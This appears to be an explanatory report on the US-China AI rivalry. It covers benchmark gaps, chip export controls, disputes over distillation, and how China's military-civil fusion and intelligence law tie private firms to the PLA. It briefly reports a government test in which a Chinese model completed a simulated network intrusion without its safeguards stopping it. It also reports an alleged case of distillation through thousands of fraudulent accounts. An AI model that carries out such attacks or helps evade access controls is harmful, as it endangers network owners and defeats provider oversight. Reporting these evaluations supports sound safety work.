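# The US-China AI rivalry and the military ties of Chinese technology firms

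## Who is competing, and what counts as a military tie?

The United States and China are competing to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), which both governments treat as a source of economic and military strength. Private companies do most of the building in both countries, so their dealings with the armed forces have become a government concern. The US government restricts trade with Chinese firms that it judges to serve China's military, while American AI companies also have military customers. Much of the argument depends on what people mean by a "tie", which can be anything from an army downloading a free program to a company and an army running a laboratory together.

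### The companies and the armies

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) lists the leading American companies as three firms that began as AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and several technology giants that added AI models to older businesses, including Google, Meta, Amazon and the chip designer Nvidia. Gul judges that the contest for the most capable model is largely between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

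China's field is wider, and its companies have more unusual origins. DeepSeek, the best known abroad, began as a side project at a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Moonshot AI is a start-up in the same city. Many of the rest are large companies with other main businesses: Alibaba (online retail), ByteDance (TikTok), Tencent, Baidu, Huawei (telecoms equipment), Xiaomi (phones) and Meituan (food delivery). iFlytek, known for speech recognition, and SenseTime, known for image recognition, also have families of AI models. Because the companies' owners and histories differ so much, proof that one works for the army is very little evidence that another does.

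The two countries' best models score close together on public tests. In *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the state newspaper China Daily cited an estimate by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3 percent in the autumn of 2026, down from 9 percent in May. Stanford University's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7 percent in March, so its size depends heavily on who measures it and how. The article also quotes Yu Xiaohui, former president of a Chinese telecommunications research academy, on China's weaker performance in demanding reasoning and using software tools. The tests cover general tasks and do not measure what either army can do with the models.

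China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), serve "the Communist Party of China", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The PLA won the civil war for the Party before the People's Republic existed, and the Party directs it through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. An earlier edition, *China Primer* (2025), lists four arms besides the army, navy, air force and rocket force, including one for cyberspace, and places the People's Armed Police and the militia under the same commission. A technology company that sells a camera system to the People's Armed Police is therefore supplying a paramilitary force under the body that commands the PLA, whereas a city police bureau buying the same system would be a civilian customer.

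The Pentagon is the headquarters of the US armed forces and the everyday name for the department that runs them, which answers to an elected president and now issues its documents as the Department of War. The department buys from American AI companies and assesses Chinese ones, both in a list of firms it considers Chinese military companies and in an annual report that Congress has required for 25 years. The latest edition, the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), said that Beijing had been catching up in generative AI, which produces text, images or code, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025).

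### Four technical terms

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers adjust during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. In July 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

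Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights and run it on their own computers. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, which customers can reach only through the developer's servers, and from fully open-source ones, whose developers also publish the code and training data. The leading American models are mostly closed, while comparable Chinese ones are mostly open. A company that runs a closed model can watch for suspicious requests and cut a customer off, but it can't do either once it has published the weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is far too many to run on a laptop, but an army can afford the servers it needs.

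Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This transfers some of the stronger model's abilities, usually for much less than it would cost to develop them from scratch. Because the developer needs only the answers, distillation also works on closed models.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model. It comes mainly from specialised chips, and Nvidia is their leading designer. Chips are physical goods made in a few factories, so a government can stop them at customs. Model weights are harder to control because they are files that can be copied across a border in an afternoon.

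### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 summits

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a national plan for AI. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It also listed weaknesses, including in high-end chips. A short section on the armed forces called for regular communication between research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry, and for AI to support command, decision-making and defence equipment. The wider policy of using civilian technology for military needs, and military technology for civilian ones, is called military-civil fusion. The plan is good evidence of what the government wanted in 2017,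 but it doesn't show that any particular company complied.

Washington acted on that weakness on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced limits on China's ability to buy advanced computing chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced chips. The bureau, which licenses sensitive exports for the US Commerce Department, gave a mainly military reason, saying that China used such computing to develop weapons and to speed up military planning and logistics. Thea Rozman Kendler, a senior bureau official, tied the rules to Beijing's ambition to lead in AI by 2030. Many of the new licence requirements covered goods bound for China whoever the buyer was, so they applied even without proof that a given firm served the PLA.

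DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 (Siegler, *DeepSought*, 2026). Six days later, the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post (Fortune, 2025), referring to the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked the United States into the space race. The next day, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing nearly 600 billion dollars in market value, a one-day record at the time. BBC's *China's DeepSeek AI shakes industry and dents America's swagger* attributes the alarm to the model's cost, which DeepSeek's developers put at 5.6 million dollars, a tiny fraction of what American companies were spending. Gene Munster, a technology analyst, doubted the figure, and President Donald Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. A year later, Siegler judged that the market shock had been "more of a hiccup".

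The comparison with Sputnik also obscures a difference that matters when assessing military ties. A Soviet state programme launched Sputnik on a rocket it had designed as a missile, so the military link was obvious. R1 came from an offshoot of a hedge fund. Its success showed that a Chinese company could build a strong model, but not whether that company had any connection to the PLA.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. The first meeting was in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, and the two governments' accounts of it differed on commercial details and geopolitics, according to The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models out of the hands of nonstate actors. In September, ten days before Xi arrived in Washington, Trump said he wanted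 to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Lim and Wen.

During the Washington visit from 23 to 25 September, the two countries agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while Xinhua's list uses "AI". At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Despite the warmth, Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes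 fresh friction in the background over American restrictions on AI chips.

### Four kinds of military tie

An official or journalist who reports that a company has "links to the military" may be describing any of four situations. These differ in what the company did and knew, and they leave different evidence. An invented language-model developer, Heron, which could be Chinese or American, can illustrate all four.

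In the simplest case, the army uses Heron's work without Heron's help. Heron publishes an open-weight model, and an intelligence unit downloads it, installs it on a network with no outside connection and uses it to summarise intercepted radio messages. Heron receives no money and does not know about the use, so its contracts and accounts would contain no record of it. Evidence would have to come from the user's side, such as a paper by military researchers that names the model, a patent application from a military institute, or an army's request for servers able to run it. Download counts are little help, since they seldom identify who is behind a download. The developer's nationality also matters little here, because an army can download a rival country's model as easily as one from home. If the model were closed and the unit reached it through an account in a false name, Heron's own logs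 might identify the unit, and Heron could be at fault for failing to check them.

A sale requires a decision by the company. Suppose the army's logistics command pays Heron for a version of its model adapted to military supply codes, and Heron's engineers install and maintain it. The best record would be a procurement notice, in which a military body publishes what it wants to buy or has bought, but a contract or an entry in Heron's annual report would also serve. China's army publishes many such notices. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, covering fields such as command, surveillance and targeting. A request establishes what the army wanted. An award notice also names the winner, but it does not establish that the product arrived or worked. The army may keep its most sensitive purchases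 out of public view. The winner may also be a reseller that builds its product on Heron's free model, in which case a notice that mentions Heron records the reseller's sale.

Joint work is a closer tie than a sale because the product does not exist when the work begins. Heron and a naval university spend two years teaching a group of unmanned boats to search a stretch of sea together. The university provides sea trials and officers who know the task, Heron provides engineers and compute, and each side gains knowledge it lacked. The State Council asked for this kind of cooperation in its 2017 plan. Evidence would include papers with authors from both institutions, shared patents, a grant that names both, or the announcement of a joint laboratory. Shared authorship alone is weak evidence, because an author may have changed jobs between the research and the publication, or may have helped a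 former supervisor without Heron's involvement. A funding acknowledgement or a run of papers over several years is much stronger evidence.

In the fourth kind of tie, the army helps the company. Heron gets some of the help it asks for, which could be an investment from a military fund, recordings from military sensors to train on, time on a military supercomputer, intelligence about a foreign competitor, or protection for its data centre against spies and hackers. Heron need not deliver anything in return, at least at first. Shareholder registers and stock-market prospectuses can reveal the money. The other kinds of help rarely appear in public records, and an outsider would probably learn of them only from a leaked letter, a court case or a government's disclosure of its own intelligence, which the public usually cannot check. An application shows only that Heron asked for help, so a separate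 record is needed to show that the army agreed. A subsidy from a city government or a science ministry is state support, but it counts as military support only if the money or the conditions come from the armed forces.

One company can have several of these ties at once, and one kind of tie can lead to another. An army that has run Heron's free model for a year may pay for a better version, and the paid work may grow into a joint laboratory. Each step needs its own evidence, because proof of an earlier step doesn't show that a later one followed.

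The four kinds sort ties by the company's role, not by how much the army gains. A free model that thousands of officers use every day without telling its developer may do more for an army than a small contract for translation software. But only the contract shows that the company chose to serve the army and is something the company could refuse to renew.

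## How does the competition change what each country builds?

The rivalry has changed how both countries develop AI. Washington has sped up building permits and resisted regulation, and American companies have limited who can use their best models. Chinese companies, which can't get enough advanced chips, have concentrated on models that need less compute and have given many of them away. In most independent tests in 2026, the best Chinese models performed about as well as American models released four to eight months earlier.

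### How far apart are the models?

Testers often measure how far a Chinese model trails by how much earlier an American model reached the same score. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since tested newer models. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, which looked only at hacking skills, found leading open-weight models trailing by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

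Other measurements put the two countries almost level. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the distance between the top models "has closed almost completely". Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Bloomberg's autumn estimate was 3 percent. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said China had caught up at the frontier, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger Zvi disagreed in *On Kimi K3*, putting the model at least four months behind, with six months as his best guess.

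These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in score can represent months of work. In 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index, a lag of four months. Leading models score somewhat above 150, so the same gap can be described as 5 percent or as four months.

The choice of test matters even more. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an American model already on sale, the same tasks and recorded these scores, in percent:

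| Test | Task | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | Yes | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Yes | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | Yes | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| CTF-Archive | Difficult hacking puzzles | Yes | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | No | 41.7 | 78.0 |

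Both models score close to full marks on the mathematics test, so it can't show which is better. The American model scored almost twice as high on PortBench. CAISI keeps that test private, so developers could not have trained their models on the questions. But the gap is also wide on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so difficulty probably matters at least as much as secrecy. An average dominated by easy tests will show near parity even if one model is much better on hard ones.

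Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of web page code based on people's preferences rather than correct answers, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, The Decoder reported. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 48-point lead means users would prefer Kimi K3's work in about 57 percent of comparisons. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, Kimi K3 solved about 39 percent, while some American models solved close to 90 percent.

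Developers and governments also have reasons to favour particular results. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly on par with current American models, but CAISI's private tests gave lower results, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the contest. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" in a statement issued by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Still, CAISI describes its methods, and it ran the mathematics tests with instructions from Z.ai. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without them. The British results also fall in a similar range, so political bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

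Hacking has the most obvious military use of the abilities tested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether several models could break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a program in 41 attempts, while the strongest American models did so in about 20. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it. The simulated network had no defenders, so success there doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded one.

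It is uncertain whether the gap has narrowed or widened since the summer. Bloomberg Intelligence's autumn figure suggests that China was still gaining. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months. A single strong release could overturn that forecast, as Kimi K3 overturned the comfortable assumptions of July.

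### Computing power, money and use

The United States has a much clearer lead in resources. American private investment in AI came to 285.9 billion dollars, according to Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's figures, and American organisations produced 50 notable models to China's 30. Private investment is a poor basis for comparison, though, because state funds play a larger part in China. Still, in January 2026, AI leaders from Alibaba, Tencent and Z.ai said publicly that China had little chance of catching up soon and cited the chip controls, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). One analyst suspected that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips. More concrete evidence of a shortage came in the summer, when Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of compute, according to UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*,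 a Mexican university's summary of press reports.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 120 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later in 2025. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Moonshot benefited from going second, when better methods were available. But even if the true ratio is several times smaller, the comparison shows that a company can nearly match another's model with much less computation.

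Which country's models appear more widely used depends on whose use is counted. According to Gul, Xiaomi's models accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among many models, within 12 months of their launch. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch to whatever is cheap, and its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or a company's own service. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek trailed American companies in adoption, although downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January of that year.

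### The two governments' plans

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". Its three parts cover faster innovation, building data centres and power supplies, and AI diplomacy, which includes selling American chips and models to allies and keeping advanced chips from rivals. In the plan, the White House asks federal agencies to remove rules that slow AI companies down, encourages open-weight models, and calls for the armed forces to adopt AI more quickly.

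China's State Council set out its "AI Plus" policy the following month, calling for AI in scientific research, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The policy aims for use of new AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, although what would count as use is unclear. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 promotes the same broad use of AI. The Party leadership's proposals for the plan, published in October 2025, also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software.

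The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote in *Two Loops* (2026) that leading American labs had bet on superior hardware to produce transformative models, while China had organised around "open development and rapid deployment". The two countries' plans overlap more than this suggests, since Washington also wants wide use of AI and Beijing also wants the best chips. The main difference is which problems each government most wants to solve. The American plan focuses most on land, electricity and regulation, which could slow companies that already have chips and money. The Chinese plans focus most on getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, and on ending the country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

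### Permits, subsidies and regulation

Faster permits are the most direct result of the American plan. On the day of its release, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to shorten environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to offer federal land for them. The order's effect on construction is harder to judge, because American companies were already investing heavily for commercial reasons.

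The rivalry is easier to trace in subsidies for chip factories. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for factories in the United States and barred recipients from expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years, a condition that a purely industrial subsidy would not have needed. China started the third phase of its national chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. The goal of replacing foreign suppliers predates the 2022 export controls, as the concerns about chips in the 2017 plan show, but the controls made it far more urgent.

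American companies and politicians also cite China when they argue against regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from differing state laws, and pointed to DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead had become narrow. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made a similar case in Congress that summer. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

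The argument has some force, because a company that must follow many different state laws spends time and money on compliance, and a six-month lead leaves little time to spare. But the people who make it often stand to gain from lighter rules, and China's record counts against it. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to register public chatbots with the authorities and submit them to security assessments. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai closed much of the gap under those rules. This shows that a country can regulate its AI companies while they catch up, but the Chinese rules deal largely with political content, so they don't show how much strict safety testing would slow companies down.

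### Scarce chips and open models

Beijing wants Chinese companies to train their models on Chinese chips, and at least one has done so successfully. Meituan, the food-delivery company, trained LongCat 2.0 without any Nvidia hardware, and within weeks of its release in June 2026 the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, Gul writes. Getting enough Chinese chips is harder. Chinese developers "can't get the volume" from domestic chipmakers, the technology consultant Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent. After Trump approved the sale of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, Beijing hesitated to let companies import it. Imports would ease the shortage but take orders away from Chinese suppliers.

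Developers who lack chips have a strong reason to use less computation. One common method is to divide a model into many specialised parts and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time, so each answer needs less than a tenth of the computation it would need if the model used them all. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts describe this approach as typical of Chinese companies and say the companies may give up some performance for it.

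Scarcity also helps explain why so many of these companies publish their models' weights. A company with few servers can't serve the whole world, but if it releases the weights, customers can run the model on their own machines. The release also earns the company a reputation that would be hard to get through advertising, and outside programmers improve its software without pay.

Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, though. American developers use the same divided design, and OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, while Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, one of its largest models, closed. The newest Chinese models aren't small, either. Kimi K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Zvi notes that Kimi K3's published scores come from runs at maximum effort, in which it typically produces much more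 text than its American competitors.

### The dispute over distillation

American companies offer copying as another explanation for cheap Chinese models. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, a third Chinese developer, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil its Claude models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek that month in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China.

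Outsiders can't see Anthropic's customer records, so the public has only the company's word for the totals and for who was behind the accounts. The specific numbers are more credible than a general complaint, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and favours tighter controls on China. The exchanges broke its terms of service and its ban on use from China, but that doesn't necessarily mean they broke a law.

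Even if the totals are exact, they don't show how much the copying helped. Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At a generous 10,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would contain 160 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, roughly 90 times as many. So distillation on this scale could not replace the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its general knowledge, but it could help a great deal in the shorter second stage, when developers teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Zvi's judgement of Kimi K3 is consistent with this. He calls the model "somewhat distilled" and thinks Moonshot is closer to the frontier in the second stage than in the first.

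Chinese critics object to the accusation itself. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique that American labs have relabelled as theft and a security threat. The critics are right that developers everywhere distil their own large models into smaller ones, but this does not answer the complaint about using false accounts to distil a competitor's model. Their description of the American response as a crackdown is harder to dispute. In April the White House issued a memorandum against distillation, both houses of Congress took up bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, otherwise fierce rivals, began to coordinate their defences. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that train their systems on American models without permission.

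Access to the most capable American models has also narrowed, though only partly because of the rivalry. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws. That rule would make sense even if China had no AI industry, since criminals could misuse the same models. The Chinese lab Z.ai had the same concern in August 2026, and delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gave defenders some time to prepare, but unlike the American companies' registration rule, it was temporary.

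### One race or several?

Some analysts conclude that the two countries have different goals. In their view, American companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at almost any mental task, while China wants useful AI throughout its economy. Shortages and government policy have pushed Chinese developers to compete "along other axes of progress", according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. If they are right, a ranking of the smartest models misses much of what China is trying to do. A factory inspecting parts gains more from a mediocre model than from none, and so does an army's supply depot.

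Statements from DeepSeek and Alibaba suggest that they want to build more than cheap, practical tools. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as his company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said he was aiming for a system that surpasses people, and Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years. A developer that wanted only cheap, practical tools would have had little reason to build a model as large as Kimi K3. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that limited compute and capital were holding Chinese labs back, which suggests that many of them would build larger models if they could.

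The idea of separate races therefore describes the two governments' plans better than the leading companies' ambitions. A larger supply of chips would test this idea. If Chinese developers prefer small, practical models, they would probably use the extra chips to serve more customers with the models they have. If scarcity has been holding them back, they would probably start much larger training runs as soon as they could.

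## How does China's system connect private firms to the military?

The PLA can simply download an open-weight model, but it usually needs a supplier to fit one to its own maps, radios and procedures. For decades its suppliers were mostly state-owned arms groups and a few universities with military ties. Military-civil fusion is the Party's attempt to bring in other companies and institutions. In peacetime the policy seems to work mainly by offering firms contracts and money, although Chinese law also gives the state broad powers to demand their help.

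### From Deng Xiaoping to Xi Jinping

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, trace the idea to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao called for "Military-Civil Fusion with Chinese characteristics" in 2007, but few people in the United States paid attention, according to Tobin, Goldman and Kurata's *Beyond Fusion* (2024). Xi made fusion a national strategy. Deng had wanted the arms industry to help the civilian economy, whereas Xi also wanted civilian companies and universities to strengthen the armed forces. In 2017 the Party set up a Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission, which brings together leaders of the main Party, state and military bodies.

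The government promoted the phrase in the mid-2010s with policy documents and trade fairs, but the term has since become rarer. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, writes that the authorities censored it in 2019 as foreign criticism grew. Ho, in the South China Morning Post, noted that Premier Li Keqiang had dropped it from the government's annual report to the legislature, which had included it since 2014. Cheung thinks officials wanted less foreign scrutiny. He quotes no official who explains the change, and McFaul and colleagues call the reasons unclear, but the timing supports his explanation.

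The goals of military-civil fusion survived under a different name. An official English text, China Daily's *Deeper Civil-Military Integration* (2021), refers to building "an integrated national strategic system and capability". Cheung searched major state media and the defence ministry's website for the Chinese version of this phrase and found fewer than 20 uses a year on average from 2017 to 2021, then 127 in the first nine months of 2023. Xi had discussed the concept with military delegates that March. It is broader than fusion because it also covers strategic reserves, infrastructure and preparation for a major war.

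The fusion commission was still in charge of fusion work in 2023, according to a scholar at the PLA's National Defence University whom Cheung cites. Cheung expected it to share that work with the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body created that year. The US Department of War reported that in July 2024 the Party leadership promised further defence industry reforms to promote fusion, but gave no details or timetable. So the policy continues, and a fall in the number of documents that mention "fusion" is poor evidence that Beijing has lost interest.

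### From notice to contract

Private firms often first deal with the PLA by bidding on its contracts. Military units post requests on public procurement websites, and Probasco and colleagues found the AI requests strikingly explicit about sensitive needs. They think the PLA was trying to reach commercial firms outside the traditional arms industry. Most of the requests had small budgets, and many required results within three to six months.

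Other purchases are closed, and the PLA may invite only a few firms to bid or negotiate with just one. McFaul and colleagues argue that so many firms compete for small public jobs partly to gain access to this closed market, where less competition can bring higher profits. Registered military suppliers also gain prestige and subsidies, and The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* also mentions tax incentives.

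A firm that develops or makes weapons needs a secrecy qualification, which depends on how sensitive its work will be. It also needs a licence to produce items on an official list, and approval as an equipment contractor, which includes a check on its quality control. The secrecy rules restrict foreign ownership, which can be a problem for internet companies with overseas shareholders. A firm selling ordinary software to the military may need none of these, so a sale doesn't show that the firm is qualified to handle secrets. A firm can also hold a secrecy qualification without having sold the military anything.

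Suppose that Heron, the invented language-model developer, is Chinese and that a naval unit wants software to sort its maintenance reports. The unit typically starts by posting a notice that describes the task, the deadline and the required qualifications. Heron registers, obtains the full documents, and submits a technical plan and a price. A panel compares the bids, and the unit then publishes an award notice that names the winner and up to three of the most competitive bidders. The notice usually includes the price, though McFaul and colleagues found no price in just over a quarter of AI award notices.

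Delivery and testing then take place out of public view. If the software works, the unit may order the next version directly from Heron, and that second contract may never be made public. Real award notices can be just as terse. One from January 2024 says that Northwestern Polytechnical University would receive about $167,000 to develop a decision system combining people, machines and several kinds of data, which could describe many military tasks.

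The PLA can also exclude suppliers. It barred a private technology company in Taiyuan from military procurement for a year for submitting false bid documents, even though the company held clearance for classified projects.

### Investors, universities and Party committees

State investment can also connect private firms to the military. A national military-civil fusion fund began work in 2018 with registered capital of 56 billion yuan, and local governments have their own funds. A fund that buys shares in a firm can ask for a board seat and introduce the firm to military customers. But many state investors have civilian aims. In 2021, an entity backed by China's internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a board seat, which gave the state a say in a company that decides what hundreds of millions of people watch. That stake alone does not tie ByteDance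 to the military.

Universities can connect firms to the military even when the firms sell it nothing. The best known are the Seven Sons of National Defence, seven public universities that work closely with the PLA and answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Their work goes well beyond basic science. Nanjing University of Science and Technology, for example, teaches courses on target recognition and intelligent rocket systems, and Harbin Engineering University won a contract to model swarms of underwater drones. A company that opens a joint laboratory with one of the seven gains access to researchers who know what the military needs and to graduates the company may later hire. The universities also do plenty of civilian engineering, so a laboratory's projects and funding are better evidence of military ties than the partner's name.

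The Party's constitution requires any workplace with at least three Party members to form a Party organisation, and company law requires firms to provide what it needs for its activities. In state-owned companies, the Party committee considers major decisions before the board does. In private firms, the committee's formal job is to promote Party policy and see that the company obeys the law, and its actual influence varies. A committee gives officials a convenient way to reach managers and could help them press a reluctant firm to cooperate. But large Chinese companies of every kind have one, so its presence is very weak evidence that a firm does military work.

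### What can the state compel?

In a war, the government could requisition civilian equipment and premises without waiting for bids. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows this after a formal decision to mobilise, with compensation for the owners. Data centres would be obvious candidates for requisition. A 2020 revision of the separate National Defence Law made threats to China's "development interests" grounds for mobilisation, which widened the circumstances in which the state could use such powers. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for better coordination of mobilisation between the army, local governments and civilian sectors. These emergency powers don't explain why a firm would sell to the PLA in peacetime.

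The National Intelligence Law of June 2017 applies at all times. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with" state intelligence work according to law, and to protect any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand that help. Articles 16 and 17 allow their officers to question people, examine files, and take over communications equipment, vehicles and buildings. The law covers both military and civilian intelligence agencies, so PLA intelligence officers can invoke it.

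Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, reads these duties broadly. He found no explicit right to refuse in the law, no definition of intelligence work, and no procedure for halting an improper demand. The law punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work, but it is unclear whether refusing alone counts. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a briefing from Sweden's national China centre, concludes that the law covers every organisation in China, including foreign companies' local subsidiaries. She also thinks it can apply to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries.

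The May 2017 draft listed "enterprises" among those with a duty to help, but the final version mentions only organisations and citizens. Tanner saw the change as a concession, while Carlsson thinks the drafters chose the general word "organisations" so that nobody would be left out. Carlsson's reading is more natural, since a company is plainly an organisation.

Jeremy Daum, an American scholar who translates Chinese law, argued for a narrower interpretation in 2024, doubting that Article 7 was ever meant to make people take an active part in gathering information. The article has no penalty of its own, and the words "according to law" make it subject to limits in other statutes. He also pointed to Article 11, which directs the agencies towards foreign-linked conduct that harms China's security or interests. Huawei obtained a legal opinion that the law did not extend to its overseas subsidiaries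 or to staff outside China. DigiChina noted another possible limit in the draft Data Security Law, which required police and security agencies to follow "strict approval procedures" before consulting companies' data, although the same article required the companies to cooperate.

The two readings are closer in practice than they look. Daum accepted that a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist. Carlsson says the pressure comes from the Party's power over courts and companies, and that the law confirmed an existing practice. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by the Canadian intelligence service, describes the law the same way. If they are right, repealing Article 7 would change little for a Chinese executive approached by State Security.

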